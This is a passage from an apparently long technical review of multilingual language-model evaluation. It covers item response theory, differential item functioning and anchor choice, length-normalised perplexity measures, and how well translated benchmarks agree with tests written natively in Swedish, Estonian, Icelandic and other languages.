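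To see whether the same items are hard everywhere, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all languages put the items in the same order of difficulty. On MGSM it was 0.54. Unrelated orders would give about 1/11, or 0.09, with 11 languages. For *m* languages, W converts into the average rank correlation between two of them:

average correlation = (*m* × W − 1) / (*m* − 1)

For MGSM, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages is (11 × 0.544 − 1) / 10, or about 0.50, so the order of difficulty carries over moderately well. German and Russian agreed best, with a correlation of 0.72, and French and Telugu were among the worst pairs, at 0.19. In the six subject areas of Global-MMLU, W was between 0.51 and 0.66.

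Dhar and colleagues also fitted a model with a second number for each item, its discrimination *a*:

P(correct) = logistic(*a* × (θ − *b*))

An item with high discrimination separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model whose ability is one logit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success when *a* is 2, but only 62% when *a* is 0.5. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages. W was about 0.18 on MGSM, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.10. Noise in the estimates explains only part of this, because discrimination values from two random halves of the models, tested in the same language, had a correlation of 0.61. A problem that separates models by reasoning ability in English may therefore separate them by reading ability in Telugu.

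To align the scales of the two languages for the DIF test, they used as reference the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, 63 of the 250 in MGSM. They assumed that the difficulty of these items had not shifted, then measured how far the difficulty of each of the other 187 had shifted relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items had shifted significantly, with a range from 34% to 63% across languages. If none of the reference items shifted, this is about 36% of the whole test. On Global-MMLU the share was 31.8%.

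| Global-MMLU, compared with English | Items that shifted | Average size of shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

The average size of the shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global-MMLU, counting all tested items. If a model has an even chance of solving an item in English (θ − *b* = 0) and the translation is 1.14 logits harder, its chance falls to 1 / (1 + *e*^1.14) = 1 / 4.13, or about 24%. The drop is smaller for stronger models. The same shift lowers a 90% chance to 74% and a 98% chance to 94%.

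These are absolute sizes, so they don't show how many items became harder and how many easier. If an item becomes 1.14 logits easier, a model's chance of answering it correctly rises from 50% to 76%. If the shifts in the two directions balance, the average score in the language hardly changes, even though the difficulty of many items has changed.

Some of the average shift is also noise. If each of 102 models has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is 1/√(102 × 0.25), or 0.2 logits. Two such estimates would differ by about 0.22 on average even if the true difficulty were the same, which is small compared with 1.14. The estimates are much less precise for items that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Global-MMLU seems to have many of these items, which would explain why it has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer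 significant ones.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages than the others, because their order of difficulty agreed better (W of 0.65 against 0.56). But in the DIF results, questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest share of shifted items, at 45%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. Shifts may be easier to detect in the science questions, on which the models' answers were less predictable. Either way, the evidence that science questions are safe to translate is weaker than the agreement in difficulty order suggests.

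Some of the DIF on MGSM probably comes from known faults in its translations and marking. For example, a marking program that misreads "2.000" in French makes items with large answers look harder in that language. Dhar and colleagues cite the original test, whose translations and marking Peter and colleagues corrected. The models Dhar and colleagues tested all have fewer than 20 billion parameters, so DIF rates may differ for the strongest systems of late 2026. Both tests in the study are translations from English, and neither includes items generated from Wikidata.

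### Why the answers cannot separate a weak model from a hard test

The DIF test had to assume that 63 items stayed the same, and no amount of data would have removed the need for such an assumption. The reason is in the formula. The Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so a researcher can add any constant *c* to both:

(θ + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = θ − *b*

Suppose the English items have an average difficulty of 0 and a model has an ability of 1 in English, so it solves a typical item 73% of the time. In Swahili, it solves the same item 50% of the time. Its ability in Swahili may be 0, with the items as hard as before. Its ability may also still be 1, with the Swahili wording making every item 1 logit harder, or each change may account for half of the drop. All three explanations predict the same probability of a correct answer for every model on every item, so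 they fit the table of right and wrong answers equally well.

Testing more models or writing more items reduces sampling error but doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because they make identical predictions at any sample size. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states this result for a closely related model and adds that, given at least three items and very large groups, this shift is the only thing that can't be determined from the answers.

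The answers do show how items move relative to one another and how models compare. If one question seems to become 2 logits harder in Swahili while another stays level, the 2-logit shift between them is real, although, as Wallin and Huang note, the data can't show which of the two moved. For models, suppose A drops from an ability of 2.0 in English to 1.0 in Swahili, and B from 1.0 to −0.5. If the Swahili items are actually 0.7 logits harder, the real losses are 0.3 and 0.8 instead of 1.0 and 1.5, but B still loses 0.5 logits more than A. A claim that one model copes better with Swahili than another is therefore much safer than a claim about how much either of them loses.

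### What anchor items assume

Items that a researcher assumes to be equally hard in both languages are called anchors. A good anchor settles the constant, because *c* then has to be zero. A bad anchor also settles it, at the wrong value. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, which fits a Greek test well. Let three items be exactly as hard in Greek as in English, and let the fourth and fifth be easier by 0.6 and 0.8 logits, perhaps because their Greek labels are copies of the English ones. If the researcher happens to use the fifth item as the anchor, everything moves by 0.8:

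| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Ability in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | correct |
| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |

The three sound items now look faulty and the worst one looks perfect, yet both rows predict the same answers. One way to avoid choosing an anchor is to pick the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes. This sets the median change to zero, and it recovers the true changes here because three of the five items didn't move. It fails if more than half of the items moved in the same direction, which a poor translation program might cause.

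The anchors that Dhar and colleagues chose have the same weakness. They are the items with the most stable ranks, and ranks don't change when every item's difficulty shifts by the same amount. If poor translation had made all 250 Telugu problems 1 logit harder, the method would have picked the same anchors and counted the whole logit as lower ability in Telugu. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items and isn't an effect of the language as a whole. The first claim is well supported, but the DIF test can't establish the second, because aligning the two scales removes any language-wide effect before the test begins.

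For items made from Wikidata, a DIF test would probably catch a fault confined to one relation but miss one that affects them all. The wrong Czech word for "capital" affected every item of one relation, so that relation would stand out against the other 40 or so. But if a marking program rejected inflected answers for every relation, no relation would stand out, and the lower scores would look like the result of poor Czech. Only evidence from outside the answers, such as a native speaker's judgement that certain items are sound, can justify using those items as an anchor.

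### Assuming that translation changes nothing

Some researchers fix the constant by assuming that every item is an anchor. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to about 80 models in 13 languages, including Greek, Nepali and Telugu. They gave each question one difficulty for all languages, so any difference between languages had to appear as a difference in ability. They state this assumption, and that adding a constant to all abilities and difficulties would change nothing.

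The study tested whether models can draw on more knowledge of a culture when prompted in its own language. Each model answered two sets of questions in both the local language and English. The first set came from Global-MMLU and required no local knowledge. The second came mostly from regional exams, from which native speakers had selected the questions specific to the culture.

On the questions without local content, the models did worse in the local language by 0.79 logits on average, which would take a score of 75% down to 58%. On the local questions the results were mixed, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted the first gap from the second:

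knowledge gap = (local − English on local questions) − (local − English on general questions)

The advantage of using the local language for local knowledge was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, and averaged between 0.68 and 0.95 logits depending on how well resourced the languages were. The paper concludes that models can reach local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weaker general ability in the language often hides this advantage.

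The subtraction would remove any fixed disadvantage that a language has on both sets. However, the two sets were translated in opposite directions. The general questions were translated from English, so translation errors lower the local-language scores in the first gap. The local questions were translated into English, so errors there lower the English scores. Both effects enlarge the knowledge gap. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that translation errors lower scores by 4.3 points on average, which is about 0.2 logits for a model that scores 75%. If errors lowered scores that much on both sets, they would account for roughly half of the knowledge gap. The true share is probably smaller, because native speakers checked the English translations and discarded the poor ones.

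The differences between models are better evidence of a local advantage, since all models were tested on the same translations. On Chinese, the knowledge gap was 1.44 logits for the six models made in China and 0.74 for the others. Faulty questions can hardly explain that difference, so at least part of the advantage appears to be real.

### Scores made from probabilities

Researchers use a model's probabilities in recall tests, and also to compare how well it predicts ordinary text in each language. The second method avoids writing questions and marking answers, but the usual measures divide by the length of the text, which varies between languages for reasons unrelated to the model.

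The starting point is the surprisal of a token, −log₂ P(token), which is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of 50% and 3 bits if it gave 12.5%. Adding up the surprisal of all tokens gives the total for a sentence. The common measures divide this total in different ways:

- Perplexity is 2^(total bits / number of tokens).
- Bits per character is the total divided by the number of characters.
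- Bits per byte is the total divided by the number of bytes that the text takes up in a computer.

Lower is better in each case. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. The following invented example has one sentence in three languages, and the model finds each version exactly as surprising as the others, at 120 bits:

| | Tokens | Characters | Bytes | Perplexity | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
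|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24 | 120 | 120 | 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 40 | 120 | 220 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Chinese | 30 | 36 | 108 | 16 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Perplexity makes Russian look by far the best, and bits per character makes Chinese look by far the worst.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 has a lower perplexity on Russian text (9.45) than on the same text in English (49.77), even though OpenAI trained it on English. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks the Russian into small fragments, about 110 per sentence compared with 25 for English. Many fragments are easy to guess from the one before, which lowers the perplexity. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-2 scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

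To study the measures without such an unbalanced model, the researchers used 50 small models, each trained on one language of a parallel corpus. The corpus contains the same texts in ten languages, with about 20 million words in English. Each language had five models, with vocabularies of between 8,192 and 81,920 tokens. If a measure reflects how well the models learned, text length shouldn't predict its results.

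| Measure | Length of the text in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Whole-sentence total | characters | −0.38 |
| Whole-sentence total | bytes | 0.14 |
| Whole-sentence total | tokens | −0.19 |

Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the correct token in the model's ranking, so higher is better. In the first four rows, a longer text gives a better score. Perplexity depended so heavily on vocabulary size that a smaller vocabulary improved it regardless of the language.

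The researchers recommend the undivided total for whole sentences, on text that is parallel across languages. None of the three correlations for this measure was significant, but this is limited support. With ten languages, a correlation has to be about 0.65 in either direction to reach significance, so a real one of −0.38 would usually go unnoticed. Another check used BLOOM, whose training data contained more English than Chinese, very little Arabic and no Russian. Perplexity ranked Russian first, and bits per character and per byte ranked Chinese last. Only the whole-sentence total ranked the languages by their share of the training data.

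### Does parallel text make the totals comparable?

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that any of these measures can compare languages, because parallel sentences share a meaning but not a form, and a model's probabilities depend on the form. They took about 2,000 English news sentences with four German versions each: two independent translations, and a paraphrase of each, worded as differently as possible. The comparison is consistent if the English sentence scores better than all four German versions, or worse than all four. For between 47% and 52% of the sentences, depending on the measure and the model, the English score fell between the German scores.

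Averages over the whole set were consistent only for the original four sets. The researchers then made four new sets by sorting the German versions of each sentence from easiest to hardest for the model. Average surprisal per token ranged from 5.89 to 7.23 across the sorted German sets, compared with 6.91 for English. A study could therefore conclude that German is easier or harder to predict than English, depending on whether it used the easiest or the hardest set.

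*Apples to Apples?* responds that paraphrases often differ in meaning. For example, "Can you play chess?" may be a question about whether there is a board in the house, but "Do you know how to play chess?" is not. The paper repeats the experiment with only the two translations. The whole-sentence total ranked English ahead of German in every set, including sets made from the easier or the harder translation of each sentence. The order stopped changing once the sample reached about 500 sentences. The paper concedes that including the paraphrases might change the result.

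The sorted sets are an extreme case, since no test maker would pick the version of every sentence that a model finds hardest. In an ordinary translation, easy and hard word choices mostly average out, but systematic differences between translators do not. Poelman and de Lhoneux found that the French versions in their material were quite lengthy, and wordiness raises the total for every sentence. The total therefore has the same limit as the Rasch model. A high total for French may mean that the model is worse at French, or that the French text takes more bits to predict for any model. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that its proposal assumes languages carry roughly equal amounts of information, which linguists dispute.

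In the survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) instead recommend reporting measures per character, per byte or per morpheme (the smallest unit of meaning, such as the "un" in "unhappy"), because perplexity depends on the tokenizer. They acknowledge that bits per character and per byte are sensitive to how a script is encoded, which is the bias found in the 50 models. Their advice is sound for comparing two models with different tokenizers in one language, where the number of bytes is the same for both, but it doesn't carry over to comparisons between Chinese and English.

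Shani and colleagues also argue that most gaps between languages come from model design, including how models split text and how much of each language they see in training, and that little comes from languages being inherently hard. That is compatible with the case for whole-sentence totals. A language that a tokenizer splits badly may really be harder for the model to learn, and a good measure should reflect that difficulty without adding the effect of dividing by the number of tokens.

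### Probabilities in recall tests

Recall tests that rank candidate answers avoid the worst of this, because they compare names within one language and the researcher then compares accuracies across languages. Name length still matters, because the average log probability that mLAMA uses can favour names with more tokens. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw", a single token, a probability of 0.10, and splits "Vienna" into three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The average log probability is −2.30 for Warsaw and −1.61 for Vienna, so Vienna ranks first. But the probability of the whole name is 0.10 for Warsaw and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.008 for Vienna, which makes Warsaw 12 times as likely. Tokenizers split names into more pieces in some languages than in others, so this error will be more frequent in some languages, and the extra errors will look like missing knowledge.

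### A bias score that changes between languages

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, applied an invariance check to scores for social bias, which also rest on probabilities. Each item offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to continue a text, and the score measures how strongly a model prefers the stereotyped one. Kumar tested ten open models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages, and every model had a lower average score in every other language than in English. To measure how much scores change within one language, he also reworded the English items, mainly by translating them into another language and back. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could produce, but he argues that they don't show the models to be fairer in those languages. Scores on the English items correlated at 0.48 with scores on their reworded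 versions but only 0.23 with scores on their translations, or 0.27 when he kept only faithful translations. Preferences in the other languages were about as strong as in English, on a measure that doesn't dilute preferences in long Hindi sentences, and scores on the Hindi items correlated at 0.84 with scores on their reworded versions. The models thus had stable preferences in Hindi that differed from their English ones. Because all ten models read the same translations, the scores can't be used to determine whether the models hold other stereotypes in Hindi or the translated items express something else.

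## Comparisons with tests written in the language itself

A low score on a translated test can mean that the model is weak or that the translation made every item harder, and researchers cannot distinguish the two from the answers alone. Some therefore give the same models a test written in the language itself, such as a national school examination, and check whether the results lead to the same conclusions.

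A translated test can rank models correctly within a language but get the size of the gap between languages wrong. A Swedish company needs the ranking to choose a model, while a developer needs the size of the gap to decide where to collect more training text. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in English and would score 88%, 78% and 68% on a perfect Swedish translation. If a bad translation lowers each Swedish score by another 10 points, the ranking stays the same, but the gap to English looks like 12 points instead of 2.

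A benchmark written in Swedish can directly check only how an automatically built Swedish test ranks models, because the same models are run on both. A model's scores on a Swedish exam and an American one can differ because of its command of Swedish or because the exams' questions differ in difficulty.

### Local questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tried to combine local content and parallel items in one test, *MultiLoKo*. They started from the 6,000 most visited pages in each of 31 Wikipedia editions. Annotators rated passages from 1 (a topic that only speakers of the language know, such as a Swedish singer unknown abroad) to 5 (a topic known everywhere, such as YouTube) and dropped those above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer. Other annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one. A question stayed only if their answers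 matched the original.

This produced 500 questions per language. Human translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. Google Translate was used for the same translations, so that human and machine translation could be compared.

Eleven models from 2024 or earlier answered half of the questions, 250 per language, and a program accepted only exact matches with the answer key. Two differences matter most:

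question-language effect = score on local questions in their own language − score on the same questions in English

local effect = score on local questions − score on English questions translated into that language

(The paper defines the sign of the local effect in two opposite ways, but only this one fits its reported model rankings.) The three best models scored almost the same on average:

| Model | Average score | Best language minus worst | Average question-language effect | Range of the local effect |
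|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 points | 6.1 points | −21 to +15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 points | 6.4 points | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 points | 3.1 points | −22 to +14 |

Hupkes and Bogoychev measure parity by the gap between a model's best and worst language scores. Sampling error inflates this gap because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 31 scores. If a model had a true accuracy of 34% in every language, each score would have a standard error of 3 points, and the best and worst would still differ by about 12 points on average. The measured gaps are much larger, so most of the spread is real, but some of it comes from differences in the questions. Models scored second highest in Tagalog, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog question writers wrote easier questions.

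The English translations help separate hard questions from weak language skills. The Bengali questions ranked 26th easiest when the models answered in Bengali but 4th easiest in English, so the models seem to have had more trouble with the language than with the facts. The Russian questions fell from 7th easiest in Russian to 21st in English.

Most models did better when they answered local questions in the local language, although they are generally stronger in English. The weaker models are an exception. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 2.2 points higher in English on average. Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of this analysis because it didn't give its English answers in a form that the marking program could read. It scored 4.8% on the English questions, which gave it a misleading 24-point advantage in the local languages.

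The local effect averaged less than a point for each of the three best models because large positive and negative values cancelled out. For a single language, the difference between scores on two separate sets of 250 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. By chance alone, the largest difference among 30 languages would be about 9 points, and the observed extremes are about twice that. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on translated and local questions ranked the languages rather differently, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

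The ranking of the 11 models was the same on both kinds of question. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models but not for setting priorities among languages. The ranking result is limited because it concerns averages over many languages and models whose scores vary widely, from 2.5% to 34.4%. It doesn't show that a translated test would rank the models correctly in a particular language such as Khmer. Machine translation lowered every model's average, by between 2% and 34% of its score on the human translations, but the model rankings still had a correlation of 0.97.

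### What a translated score adds to what is already known

The group that estimated the effect of translation errors has also studied model rankings within single languages. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and on benchmarks written in those languages. This gave seven pairings of a translated test with a native one. Among the native benchmarks, Skolprov contains questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for professions such as medicine, and SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events.

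They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. For each pair of models, the two tests agree if they put the same model ahead, and

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

with a small correction for ties. Twenty-nine models form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. A tau of .89, the figure for Skolprov, means that the tests agree on about 384 pairs and disagree on 22. For SwedishFacts, tau was .51, or about 99 disagreements.

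A translated Swedish test can reach a high tau even if it measures only model size. The 29 models fall into four size groups, from under 1.7 billion parameters to at least 70 billion, and 315 of the 406 pairs combine models from different groups. If both tests ranked every larger group above every smaller one, and their rankings within each group were unrelated, tau would be about 315/406, or .78.

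Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked what the translated score adds once the model's size and its reading ability in the language are known, a property they call incremental proxy validity. They measured reading with Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with parallel items in 122 language variants. They then fitted two equations to the 29 models, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants that the fitting program chooses:

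native score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × reading score

native score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × reading score + *d* × translated score

R² is the share of the variation in native scores that each equation accounts for, and the difference between the two R² values is the contribution of the translated test.

| Native benchmark | Questions | τ | Added R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | .89 | .128 | robust |
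| INCLUDE exams (Lithuanian) | 534 | .87 | .076 | robust |
| NRK quiz (Norwegian) | 3,600 | .85 | .041 | robust |
| School exams (Estonian) | 1,614 | .88 | .024 | robust |
| INCLUDE exams (Estonian) | 224 | .72 | .059 | marginal |
| Citizenship tests (Danish) | 668 | .82 | .009 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | 1,292 | .51 | .035 | none |

Thellmann and colleagues call the evidence robust if the gain is statistically significant, the plausible range for *d* excludes zero, and the result holds when each of 17 model families is removed in turn. For Skolprov, *d* was 1.06, so if two models have the same size and reading score, the one that scores 10 points higher on the translated MMLU would be expected to score about 10.6 points higher on Skolprov. For SwedishFacts, *d* was 0.14 and not distinguishable from zero (p = .242).

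The added R² is hard to interpret without knowing how much variation the other predictors already explained. Size and reading ability accounted for 95.4% of the variation in the Estonian school exams, so the translated test could have added at most 4.6 points. It added 2.4, about half of what was left. It added more for SwedishFacts, 3.5 points, but judging from the reported p-value, all three predictors together account for only about 40% of the variation in those scores.

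Thellmann and colleagues interpret the results as a gradient, in which translated MMLU predicts scores on a native test well if the two cover similar school and university subjects, and poorly if the native test asks about local facts. The share of questions that depend on local culture was 14% in Skolprov and 98% in SwedishFacts. But that share alone doesn't determine how well translated MMLU predicts scores, because the Norwegian quiz, much of which is about Norway, also gave a robust result.

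They also point out that SwedishFacts is the only open-ended test among the seven. The others, and MMLU, are multiple-choice. A model may recognise the right answer in a list but fail to produce it unaided, so the weak result could come from the format, the Swedish content or both. The Danish citizenship tests are a partial check because they are multiple-choice and about 95% of their content is culturally specific. The translated test added very little there, which suggests that content matters, though one benchmark can't establish it.

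Size is a crude measure of general strength, since two models of equal size can differ greatly in quality. The researchers therefore added each model's score on the English MMLU to both equations. The translated score still made a significant contribution in six of the seven pairings, so it adds information beyond the English score.

Tau and R² don't validate a gap between languages, because both would be the same if the translation had lowered every model's score by 10 points.

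### Agreement with users' votes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were in their original language. They also tested 30 models and compared their rankings on local and translated tests with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Rankings on CMMLU, a collection of Chinese exam questions, had a rank correlation of .68 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with .47 for the machine-translated MMLU in Chinese and .49 for Global-MMLU.

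These figures are for Chinese alone, although the paper draws a general conclusion about localised tests from them. They are also quite uncertain, because only 30 models were tested. The correlation of .68 is compatible with true values from about .41 to .84, and the correlation of .47 with values from about .11 to .72. The comparison between them is somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because both tests used the same models. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites a similar result for Korean, with a correlation of .94 for a local test and .86 for a translated MMLU.

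Thellmann and colleagues object that such studies don't control for general strength, which helps a model both score well on any test and win votes. General strength would raise both correlations, so it doesn't by itself explain why CMMLU's was higher. CMMLU may measure knowledge that Chinese users value, or it may just measure general strength better than MMLU does.

Other results from the same survey support the second explanation. In Chinese, the correlation was .86 for MGSM, the translated mathematics test, and .82 for a machine-translated test of school science. Both were higher than the correlation for CMMLU, though neither test has content specific to China. What users ask for also matters, since writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in the six languages Wu and colleagues examined, and no exam in any language measures writing directly.

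### Local facts and quiz questions in newer tests

The models in those comparisons are mostly from 2024 and 2025. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer models on 1,064 open-ended questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as legal databases, dictionaries and folklore websites. *MSQA* uses the same kind of F-score as KoLasSimpleQA, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 55.6%.

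Some models ranked much higher or lower on MSQA than on SimpleQA, an English test of facts, and its Chinese counterpart. One version of Qwen 3.5 was second on both of those tests but eighth on MSQA. Chen and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that fluency in a language doesn't imply knowledge of its culture. But SimpleQA is not a translation of MSQA, so the two differ in topic and difficulty as well as language. A small change in the questions could also move a model several places, because 11 of the 21 models scored between 38.6% and 45.4% and the average margin of error was about 2.5 points.

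The question screening may also have affected the ranking. Chen and colleagues ran candidate questions through GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao. Questions that these models usually got right went to reviewers, who could revise or replace them. This probably removed facts that related models know, which would put those models at a disadvantage against Gemini and Claude. It could also shrink gaps between languages, because more questions would go to reviewers in the languages where the three models did well.

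MSQA is poorly suited to measuring those gaps anyway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Thai and Portuguese questions are easier than average and the Japanese ones harder. Declined questions also distort the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% in French but 11.3% in Chinese, where its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had scored 43.9%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. It gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all the questions, more than twice the rate of any other model, so it may have declined most of the Chinese ones.

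Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, instead kept the questions the same. Their test, TriviaRoomQA, contains 3,300 multiple-choice questions in six European languages, plus 5,340 in French only. The questions come from OpenQuizzDB, a website of quizzes that people wrote for other people, so they are closer to ordinary trivia than exam questions are. Thirty open models averaged 51% in English and French, and 45% to 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch.

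Llama 3.1 70B scored 66% in French and 63% in English, although Meta trained it mainly on English text. The likely reason is that the quizzes suit French speakers, with topics such as French cheeses. Parallel items remove differences between the questions, but not differences in how familiar the content is in each language.

On average, models answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Mosolova and Seddah read this as a sign that access to facts depends on the language. Guessing could produce a similar figure. A model that knew the same 30% of the answers in all six languages and picked one of the four options at random for the rest would score about 48% in each language, close to the observed average. It would get 0.7 × (1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶), or 58%, of the questions right in only some languages. Real models don't guess at random, and tend to favour the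 same plausible option in every language, so guessing probably explains less of the variation than this calculation suggests. Better evidence that access depends on the language comes from 181 questions that at least ten models answered correctly in English but got wrong in at least three of the other languages.

### A check of twelve Icelandic tests

A person who reads the questions can often see why a local test and a translated one give different results, which scores alone can't show. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three researchers with training in Icelandic linguistics labelled each item in samples from 12 tests used for Icelandic as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

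Fewer than half of the 250 items from the Icelandic part of MultiWikiQA were valid, although respondents in Smart's survey had rated the Icelandic questions 2.68 out of 3 stars for fluency. One question, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions no Sigurjón Nordal, and the answer key names Salvör's parents. A similar set, which GPT-4o wrote from the Icelandic Wikipedia and people then corrected, was much better.

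Machine translations did worse still. The annotators found that none of 250 items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were valid, and that fewer than 10% were valid in a small sample from MMLU. A version of Winogrande that people had translated and adapted to Iceland had no severely flawed items in the sample.

A test built from local text can still be flawed. One grammar test uses sentences from Icelandic parliamentary debates, and software damages half of them by deleting or swapping words. Some sentences are still correct after a deletion, so the answer key is wrong for those sentences. The Icelandic version of Belebele also has many flaws, although its makers say people translated it. One answer option uses the word for the bird instead of the country Turkey. If the Swedish or Estonian versions contain similar mistakes, Belebele is a less reliable control for reading ability than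 Thellmann and colleagues assume.

Ingimundarson and colleagues knew which tests came from software, and this may have influenced their labels. They also did not measure how the flaws affect model rankings. If, for example, 20% of the items are so broken that every model gets them wrong, all scores fall to four fifths of their proper value. The ranking stays the same, but a model that should score 90% scores 72%.

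### Relevance, identical questions and Wikidata

Local tests are more relevant, but they lack the identical questions needed to compare languages. A question about a Swedish singer has no exact equivalent in Thai, and nobody can say whether a Thai question about a Thai singer is equally hard. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, describe the same trade-off in seven tests for European languages. They add that machine translation doesn't guarantee comparability either, unless people check the translations. MultiLoKo allows some comparison by translating each local question into English, but it doesn't translate Bengali questions into Swahili.

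Building a test from Wikidata takes less work. A researcher can pick Swedish, Arab or Nepali subjects, as DLAMA and WILA-PopQA did for their own groups, and ask every question in every language. But requiring a label in every language removes mostly obscure local subjects, so a Swedish test would keep the part of Swedish culture already known abroad.

None of these studies compares questions generated from Wikidata with a test written in the language itself. The closest evidence concerns questions that language models wrote from texts. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, the generated version of CondaQA, an English reading test, ranked models differently from the human-written original. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that generated questions tend to be more specific and technical than real users' questions, which are often vague. Templates such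 as "Where was [X] born?" also produce specific questions, so a Wikidata test may differ from real use in the same way.

Judging from the Swedish results, a Wikidata test would probably predict SwedishFacts scores better than translated MMLU does, and Skolprov scores worse. It asks for facts about people and places, often without answer options, so it is more like SwedishFacts than translated MMLU is. Checking this would take only one more run of the 29 models and the same regression, with the Wikidata score in place of the MMLU score. A quiz would also be worth including. The models in TriviaRoomQA did best on history and geography and worst on subjects such as music, films and celebrities, so a set made mostly of capitals and birthplaces may overstate a model's everyday knowledge.

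Native benchmarks help only indirectly in measuring the gap between languages. They can't supply the missing constant that also limits tests of differential item functioning, but they can check a claim about two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points in English on a Wikidata test and trails it by 5 in Estonian. If A also trails B on the Estonian school exams, A probably does handle Estonian worse than B. If A leads B on those exams, a researcher should first reread the Wikidata test's Estonian templates and answer key.
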